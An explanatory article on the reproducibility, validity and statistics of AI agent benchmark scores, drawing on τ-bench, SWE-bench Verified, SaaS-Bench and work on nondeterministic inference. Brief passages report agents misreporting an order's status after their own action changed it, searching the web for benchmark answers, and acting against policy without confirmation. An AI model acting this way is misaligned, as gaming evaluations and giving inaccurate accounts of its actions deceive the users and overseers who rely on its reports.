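# How reproducible and measurable AI agent systems are

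## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the scaffold, that lets the model use tools over many steps. The scaffold turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command in a terminal, querying a database or clicking a button in a browser. It then returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. People compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. As with any measurement, one can ask how closely a second attempt would reproduce the score and whether the score measures the ability people take it to measure. Both questions are harder to answer for agents than for plain language models because of how agent tests work.

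Many engineers call the scaffold a harness, which is easily confused with the evaluation harness, the separate program that starts the tasks, runs agents on them, grades the results and stores the logs. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, including every model output, tool call and tool result. The grader decides whether a run succeeded, and can be a set of automatic tests, a check on the final state of a database, a second language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the scaffold and the model together. For the same reason, the research organisation Epoch AI reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, for pairs of model and scaffold, although its leaderboard shows only the best pair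 for each version of a model.

### From instruction to grade

A Terminal-Bench task is a folder of files. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components in each of the 89 tasks of version 2.0: a written instruction, a container (a sealed, disposable computer system that gives every run the same starting point), tests, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. Customer-service benchmarks have much the same parts, and readers can follow one of their runs to its end in a published trajectory.

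*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database, and a policy document with the shop's rules. Only a second language model, which plays the customer, sees the task's instruction.

In the first retail task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The instruction also specifies what Rossi will accept if the ideal keyboard is out of stock, because each task is meant to have exactly one correct final database. Success depends on a policy rule that lets the agent call the exchange tool only once per order, so the agent has to collect all the items in a list first.

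Yao and colleagues ran the task with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent asked for an email address, but the simulated Rossi gave a name and zip code instead, which the agent used to find the account. It read the order, saw that no full-size clicky keyboard with the right backlight was available, and offered alternatives. Rossi chose the model without a backlight and confirmed. The agent then called the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Rossi brought up the thermostat only after this. The agent found a suitable model, got a second confirmation, called the tool again and received an error: "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". It passed the conversation to a human colleague and wrote that the order's status was "delivered", although its own first call had changed that status.

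The grader in τ-bench is a short piece of code that multiplies two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. In another task, for example, the customer wants to know how much money each of two options would save, so the agent's replies must contain the strings 54.04 and 41.64. Rossi's run scored zero because the order ended with one exchange and the goal state had two.

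Both replacement items the agent picked matched the answer key, so it would have received full marks if the keyboard and thermostat had been tested as separate questions. The run failed because the agent acted on its first choice before hearing the second request, and that action prevented it from completing the rest of the task. Evaluating an agent differs from grading a single answer mainly because an agent changes its environment as it works, and its early choices limit what it can do later. This is also why designers prefer to grade the final state. Many different conversations can lead to the correct database, and, as Anthropic points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

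Checking the final state can also produce the wrong score. An agent that issues a return without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and can still score 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, on a flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, the grader failed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after it found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

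### Success over repeated runs

The result in Rossi's case depended partly on chance. The model playing the customer had a randomness setting that varied its wording between runs. If it had named both items in its first message, the agent might have put them into one call. Because a single run is weak evidence of how often an agent solves a task, testers repeat the task and count the successes.

Suppose an agent makes m runs at a task and c of them succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. For any k up to m, the standard estimates are:

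- pass@1 = c / m, the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k), the chance that all k attempts succeed

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

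If an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs, its pass@1 is 0.70. The ten runs form 45 possible pairs, of which 21 contain two successes, 21 contain one success and one failure, and 3 contain two failures. So pass@2, the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds, is 1 − 3/45, or 0.93, while pass^2, the chance that both succeed, is 21/45, or 0.47. Depending on which measure a paper reports, the same ten runs can suggest that the agent nearly always succeeds or that it succeeds less than half the time.

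Putting the observed rate straight into the probability formula, instead of counting, gives biased estimates. Here it gives 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for pass@2 and 0.7² = 0.49 for pass^2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k, since the square of a noisy estimate is on average larger than the square of the true rate. The counting formulas remove the bias, but their estimates are still noisy. With 7 successes in 10 runs, they give exactly 1 for pass@4 and exactly 0 for pass^8, though ten runs are too few to be certain of either.

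Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, as a programmer with a test suite can. For a shop whose customers each get one conversation, pass^k is more relevant. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this as its first criticism of the measure. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.50, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. Over eight attempts, the first agent's pass^8 is still 0.50, while the second's is 0.004. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks per attempt, and its pass^8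 was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, which means that much of the failure must have come from particular hard tasks.

### Repeatable, reproducible, valid, reliable

Writers in this field often blur several terms for the quality of a result. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again from the same setup, and reproducible if another team gets it from the published description and materials. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, makes this distinction and uses "replicability" for results from a team that builds everything anew. Older papers may use "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round, because ACM swapped them, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The same document says the other team must obtain the measurement "with stated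 precision". This matters for agents because two benchmark runs will seldom agree to the decimal, so a score without a margin of error gives a second team nothing definite to confirm or refute.

Validity means that a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A score can be repeatable without being valid. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines STeP, the agent then at the top of the leaderboard for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP scored 35.8%, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed routines for the tasks in the benchmark. For example, the agent reaches a user's profile by adding "/user/" and the name to the current web address. The score can still repeat as long as the copied sites stay the same, but the routine would break on a live site that changed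 its address scheme and would be useless on an unfamiliar site. The design made sense for STeP's developers, who had set out to build reusable routines for known tasks. The 35.8% is misleading only if it is read as the agent's success rate on the web at large.

A score is thus valid or invalid only as evidence for a particular claim. The τ-bench results include a good test of the claim that the benchmark measures how well agents follow rules. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. Common sense was evidently enough for most of the retail successes, so the retail score is weak evidence of rule-following.

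Agent reliability, unlike the other three, is a property of the agent. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean limited harm from failures. A very unreliable agent can still get nearly the same score each time it runs a benchmark. For example, an agent that solves each of 1,000 tasks half the time will score within about three percentage points of 50% in 95 of 100 runs, though nobody could predict which tasks it will solve.

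### The state of practice in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University posted *AI Agents That Matter* in July 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in May 2025. It is the natural baseline for judging later work because its criticisms are based on reruns of other people's agents.

Most of the reruns used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Three scaffolds with strong published results, LATS, LDB and Reflexion, let a model write code, test it, and improve it by search, debugging or reflection. Kapoor and colleagues ran each configuration five times and added deliberately crude baselines. One calls the model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests that come with the problem. Another, "warming", does the same but raises the randomness setting as it retries.

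| Agent | Reported accuracy (%) | Mean of five reruns (range) | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |
| LDB, Reflexion and GPT-3.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0 | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.0 | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | none | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |

No scaffold was significantly more accurate than warming, and LATS cost over fifty times as much. None of the original papers had reported cost as a headline figure. This is a problem because, as the formulas above show, retrying turns the model's pass@k into the agent's pass@1 when example tests can pick out a correct program. Anyone can then raise the score by paying for more attempts, without a new idea. Kapoor and colleagues left open the possibility that reflection and debugging might be worth their cost on problems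 harder than HumanEval's.

The first two columns of figures differ substantially. For all three scaffolds, the reported score was higher than the best of five reruns. LATS's developers had left out four problems and had checked some solutions against only part of the official tests, an error that made a difference of about three points. The 75.0% for GPT-4 alone comes from the LDB paper, where a low baseline made the new scaffold look better. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the model alone still scored 86.5% and LATS fell to 83.5%, so newer models do not explain the gap.

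Kapoor and colleagues traced such discrepancies mainly to missing standards and held benchmark developers more responsible than agent developers. Agent developers often had to write or adapt their own evaluation scripts, which introduced bugs. Repeated runs were expensive, so few papers gave error bars. At a cap of $4 per task, one run of the agent SWE-Agent on the more than 2,000 programming tasks in SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. The test environments also affected results. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so tasks that involve posting tend to fail when run in quick succession. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation.

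Shortcuts like STeP's were possible because benchmarks seldom held tasks back. Of the 33 benchmarks the group surveyed, 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. Only 8 had or planned a held-out set suited to the level of generality they aimed for. An agent that only looked up stored answers could score 100% on many of the surveyed benchmarks.

The last finding was that costs on a benchmark can differ from the costs a buyer would face. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, a system that retrieves short passages scored about the same as one that reads the whole book (67.9% against 67.8%) at about half the cost. But systems receive all of NovelQA's questions about a novel at once. For a reader with a single question, the retrieval system would have been more than twenty times cheaper.

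Evaluation tools have since improved and have exposed old faults. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), written by many of the same people, presents a shared evaluation harness that records cost and keeps every log. The team used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. The logs showed agents searching the web for the benchmark's answers, and one τ-bench scaffold had leaked data so badly that the team threw out its results after paying for the runs. Daily practice may lag behind the tools. In September 2026, *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), still described a common trap in which developers run a benchmark, see the score move by a few points, and have no idea why.

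## Why identical runs give different results

The same model in the same scaffold will solve a somewhat different set of tasks each time it runs a benchmark, so its score can move by a few points. One cause is that language models pick their words partly at random. Scores still vary when testers switch that randomness off, because the arithmetic inside the model depends on how busy the server is, and because tools and online services don't always respond the same way. An agent also builds each step on the steps before it, so a small early difference can grow.

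### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a randomness setting that testers can adjust. Suppose only two tokens are candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. The server picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the server skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

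The draw is easy to repeat because computers generate random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. But repeating the draws reproduces the run only if the scores are also the same, and they often differ.

### Why temperature 0 does not give the same output

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, when the model no longer picks tokens at random. This happens both on commercial services and on researchers' own machines running the usual open-source software. In September 2025, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

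Identical runs can give different results partly because computers round numbers. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine kept only three, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A model computes each token's score from a great many such sums.

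He found that the unpredictable timing of processor cores couldn't be the main reason a server adds the same numbers in a different order each time. Engineers commonly blamed this timing because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models have many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in any order. But a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculation that produces a token normally contains no step whose outcome depends on which core finishes first.

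The batch size does change, because a server processes many users' requests together and the number in each batch rises and falls with traffic. When the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums alone. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds up the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. He tested the effect by multiplying a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first on its own and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two answers for that row differed by up to 1,669, in a calculation where individual products were as large as a million.

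A server is deterministic in the narrow sense that exactly the same set of simultaneous requests would produce the same outputs. But users cannot control what everyone else is asking, so the output is unpredictable to them. Servers that run on processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. When an agent writes thousands of tokens in a run, there are many chances for this to happen.

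### What deterministic inference costs

He's remedy, called batch-invariant inference, is to rewrite the model's operations so that the order of additions for each request stays the same whatever the batch size. In a standard model, only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (which relates each token to earlier ones) need the change, because only they add up long rows of numbers. The rewritten operations run more slowly because they give up some of the optimisations that keep every core busy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% in SGLang, an open-source inference engine (the software that runs a model on a server), compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version.

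By late 2026, two major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, offered the feature, but neither had it on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labelled it a beta in November 2026 and warned that it may reduce performance. An earlier edition of that page listed only NVIDIA's H- and B-series chips as supported, while the later one adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that an operator has to start the server with a special option. SGLang's mode also works above temperature 0, because each request can carry its own seed, and repeating the request with the same seed always gives the same text. Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exact repetition.

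Only whoever starts the server can turn on these two settings, so someone who tests a closed model through a company's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, cannot use them. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab described nearly all such services as nondeterministic. One obstacle for commercial hosts is that batch-invariant operations slow down every request, including those from customers who don't need repeatable results. *LLM-42* offers a way to limit the extra computation to requests that need determinism. For those requests, the server generates tokens by the ordinary fast method, recomputes them with a fixed order of additions, and discards any that might differ between runs.

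Batch invariance does not guarantee identical results on every setup. Large models run on several GPUs at once, and splitting the same model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant operations do not solve this. A different chip or software version can also change the result. Batch invariance is therefore more useful to a team repeating its own run than to another team trying to reproduce that run on different machines.

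Making runs deterministic does not make a single score more accurate. A run with a fixed seed is one sample of what the agent might have done. Its score may be lucky, and repeating the run with the same seed only reproduces that score. Estimating how often an agent succeeds takes runs with different seeds, and at an overhead of 34%, ten deterministic runs use about as much compute as thirteen ordinary ones. Exact repetition is more useful for debugging. If a developer changes one line of the scaffold and everything else is deterministic, any difference in the output must come from that line.

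### Clocks, timeouts and live services

The parts of an agent system outside the model are seldom deterministic. Programs that run tests usually print how many seconds the tests took, and file listings often show when each file last changed. These details enter the model's input for the next step, so even a deterministic model may produce a different output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) names tool execution and timing as likely sources of variation, but does not measure them separately from variation inside the model.

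Time limits affect results more directly. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that takes ten minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model writing 150 tokens per second. A 32-billion-parameter model writing 30 tokens per second may need an hour for the same number of steps. Under a single time limit, the slower model would fail tasks it was on course to finish. The researchers therefore doubled the limits for the small model and multiplied them by 16 for the large one, up to a cap of two hours. Two runs of the same model can also differ if a busy server slows one of them past the time limit.

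Live services can also change between runs in ways testers don't control. Raoof and colleagues evaluated one trained 8-billion-parameter model twice on each of their benchmarks. On most, the two scores differed by between 0.3 and 3.7 percentage points, but on a set of 50 financial research tasks they differed by about 11 points. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the small number of tasks. The agent could also query a web search service and the US regulator's online database of company filings during these tasks, so changes in those services may have contributed, but two evaluations are too few to tell.

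The service that hosts the model can matter even more. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on Java projects and scored them from 0 to 100. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on the team's own servers. With the same scaffold, it scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' servers. That gap is seven times the standard deviation between runs on the team's own servers, though the OpenRouter figure comes from a single benchmark run. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1, largely because of a fault in how OpenRouter handled its tool calls.

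### How one token leads to a different strategy

A model predicts each token from all the text before it. Once two runs differ by one token, every later prediction is based on different text. This may change only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but in an agent's run, different wording can lead to a different command, which returns different information for the agent to use in its next decision.

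Bjarnason and colleagues show this happening on a task from the web framework Django. The agent had to let programmers loop directly over Django's Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed which file it needed and searched only there. It guessed correctly, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, and solved the task.

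The example shows that two runs can diverge at an unimportant phrase and end with opposite results, but it doesn't prove that the phrase caused the failure. The first run also found the right file, and failed because it later put the code in the wrong place. Another run with the same opening might have put it in the right place. Testing whether the phrase mattered would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

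Identical runs usually diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. Temperature 0 delayed the split, but the median still fell within the first 1% of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these differences, which is plausible, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

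### Ten benchmark runs of the same agent

To measure how much all this affects scores, Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran the same agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automatic tests check the fix. The team used three models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B) and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each combination of model and scaffold at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend.

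The team ran the benchmark ten times on each of the twelve configurations, collecting 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives each configuration's mean score in per cent, the standard deviation between benchmark runs, and, in brackets, the difference between the best and worst of the ten.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 (2.2) | 16.4 ± 1.2 (3.6) |
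| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 (5.0) | 22.3 ± 1.8 (5.4) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 (3.6) | 20.4 ± 1.0 (3.2) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 (5.4) | 19.2 ± 1.5 (4.6) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 (3.2) | 63.8 ± 1.6 (6.0) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 (4.8) | 35.4 ± 1.7 (5.8) |

The best and worst runs of the same unchanged agent were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from one benchmark run of each agent. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the table, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about a sixth of the time. One run per agent is therefore too few to show that a gain this small is real.

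Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that greedy decoding makes scores noisier, but good evidence that it doesn't make them repeatable. Temperature 0 can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym when the team used it instead of the setting its developers recommend.

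Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the averages suggest. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9%, and a pass^5 (five successes in five) of 15.5%. Five attempts would therefore include both successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks (52.9% minus 15.5%), and all five would fail on another 47%.

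As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and its results on the rest varied by chance. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so five attempts would give mixed results on about 27% of tasks. The same model in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained more from retries than any other configuration, with a pass@5 24.9 points above its pass@1.

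All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none was among the most capable models at the time. Consistency seems to depend on the scaffold and the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model. Devstral-2's better consistency in nano-agent might suggest that stronger agents vary less, but its results in R2E-Gym suggest the opposite.

### Repeated runs of stronger models

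Podivilov and colleagues chose GLM-5.1, a more recent open-weight model, for a repeat test because it was good enough to finish many tasks but unsteady enough to reveal variation. The AgentLens benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each tried with a relaxed simulated user and with a rude one, which makes 32 cases. Over five benchmark runs, GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks every time in 15 cases and failed every time in one. In the other 16, half of the benchmark, it passed in some runs and failed in others, though Podivilov and colleagues call these a small set of unstable cases.

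GLM-5.1 passed 72.5% of cases in an average run (pass@1), 97% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 47% in all five (pass^5). Yet the overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, because successes and failures in different cases partly cancel out and because the automatic checks are only one of the index's six equally weighted components. The other five are ratings by a language model, which give partial credit. If GLM-5.1 passed two more cases in one run than in another, its pass rate would rise by more than six points but the index by only one. The index's stability makes it useful for tracking the agent's general quality from night to night, as its developers do, but users can learn little from it about whether the agent will succeed at the same job tomorrow.

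*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested models closer to the frontier, including Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. The benchmark has 106 office tasks in 23 real web applications, such as accounting and personnel systems, and most tasks take over a hundred steps. The grader checks a list of results for each task and awards partial credit between 0 and 1. Before each run, the harness restores the applications to the same starting state.

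On a task about handling a personnel grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.68, 0.21 and 0 in three runs. In the best run, it completed the work in the personnel system, recorded two expenses and created three follow-up tasks, and failed only the part in an event-ticketing application. In the worst, it completed nothing that the grader checked. On an expense claim, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was consistent only because it failed every time, scoring 0.10 in all three runs.

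Shi and colleagues argue that the environment cannot explain these differences, because every run began from an identical state. They attribute the differences to the agent's random choices about which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. This is probably right for a difference as large as 0 versus 0.68. But restoring the data does not make the timing identical. The team mentions elsewhere that the applications process some actions in the background, so a page may not yet show what the agent has just done, and the agent may get different screens in two runs that started from the same state.

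In another of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10 of a task's 33 points because of how it filled in one early form. It had to enter a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting application. It filled in the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, as well as the company's, and the application registered her as the customer. The agent then attached the invoices and the payment to the wrong record. The report it consulted later listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance, so it concluded that nothing was wrong. Three of the nine models that attempted the task filled in the form correctly.

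Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such swings are. Across four models that attempted the tasks three times, the best of the three scores was on average about eight points higher than the score on a single attempt. Partial credit makes this variation visible. SaaS-Bench also has a strict measure, which counts a task as solved only if every check passes, and the best models solved only 3.8% of the tasks on that measure. Qwen's runs at 0.80 and 0.10 both count as failures there, so a tester who looked only at the strict result would have seen no difference between them.

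## How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging enough benchmark runs evens out the variation between them, but the resulting score still depends on which tasks the benchmark's developers happened to include. The number of runs a tester needs therefore depends on the claim. Showing that one agent beats another on the benchmark's tasks takes less evidence than showing that it does so on similar tasks in general.

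### Two sources of uncertainty

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. For a given agent, each task has a true success rate p, the share of successes over endless attempts. Let B be the variance of p between tasks. Let W be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result within a task. With N tasks and m runs of each, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the agent's true average over the whole pool) is

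SE = √(B/N + W/(N·m))

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The standard error combines error from sampling tasks with error from variation between runs of the same task. Extra runs per task shrink only the error from run-to-run variation, while extra tasks shrink both. If the claim concerns only the benchmark's own tasks, the error from sampling tasks disappears.

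Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 in nano-agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and it averaged 63.5%. The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, which is the standard error of a single run as an estimate of the agent's success on those 500 tasks. Averaging ten runs lowers the standard error to 0.35 points. For estimating success on similar tasks in general, the standard error is about 2.2 points with one run and 1.9 with ten, so ten times the computing reduces it by only about an eighth.

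A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spread it over as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the example of 400 attempts when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each. Once the tester has used every available task, only repeats can add precision.

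Error bars are far too narrow if the analyst treats every attempt as independent, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that assumes this independence. They gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The formula would give a margin of error of ±1.4 points, but they report ±8.7 points, which they evidently calculated from the average for each question, as Miller recommends.

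Related tasks cause a similar problem. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage when calculating the standard error tripled it. Agent benchmarks that take many tasks from one software project may need the same correction.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model's success rates on the questions in a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. W falls to 0, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce B.

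### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Comparisons are more precise when both agents attempt the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains this with school exams. If one candidate scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point difference is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

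For agents, the tester subtracts one result from the other on each task and averages the differences. The standard error becomes

SE of the difference = √((D + W₁/m + W₂/m)/N)

where W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' values of W, and D is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between their true success rates. Comparing two separately published scores means using the sum of the agents' B values in place of D. When both agents find the same tasks hard, D is much smaller than that sum.

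Wang calculates how large the gap between two models must be on HumanEval's 164 problems to be significant at the 5% level, when each model solves about half. The gap must reach 11 points if the models' results aren't paired by problem. Pairing them lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Across many pairs of models, Wang found that random variation between runs of the same task usually added more error to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks did. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from this variation was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs therefore reduce the error in a comparison between similar agents much more than the error in a single score.

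With one run of each agent, testers can use McNemar's test, which ignores every task that both agents solved or both failed. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that six such tasks all favour the same agent is 3%, and for five it is 6%, so a lead of fewer than six tasks cannot be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) calculate in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that the smallest detectable gap on a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks is 12.5 points.

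Srinivasan and Menzies applied the test to published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The best agent on those 48 tasks cost $170.78 to run. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks (14.6 percentage points). The difference was not significant after a correction for the number of pairs tested. A lead of seven can arise, for example, when the better agent solves ten tasks that the other fails and fails three that the other solves. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

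On seven benchmarks, they also listed the agents that no cheaper agent matched in accuracy, and compared each one with the next most expensive on the list. The gain was not significant in 27 of 35 comparisons. All four comparisons were significant on USACO, which has 307 programming problems. A non-significant result does not prove two agents equal, so a buyer may still reasonably expect the $170.78 agent to be somewhat better. But 48 tasks are too few to show whether it is worth five times the price.

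### Calculating the number of runs

Testers can work out in advance how many runs they need. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal agents and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. If s is the standard deviation between benchmark runs and Δ is the gain, the number of runs of each agent is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/Δ² ≈ 16 s²/Δ²

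The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine benchmark runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. That number would fall to eight at the lowest standard deviation Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 0.7 points, and rise to 51 at the highest, 1.8 points.

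These numbers apply to claims about the benchmark's own 500 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, Miller rearranges the paired standard error to give the number of tasks:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/m + W₂/m)/Δ²

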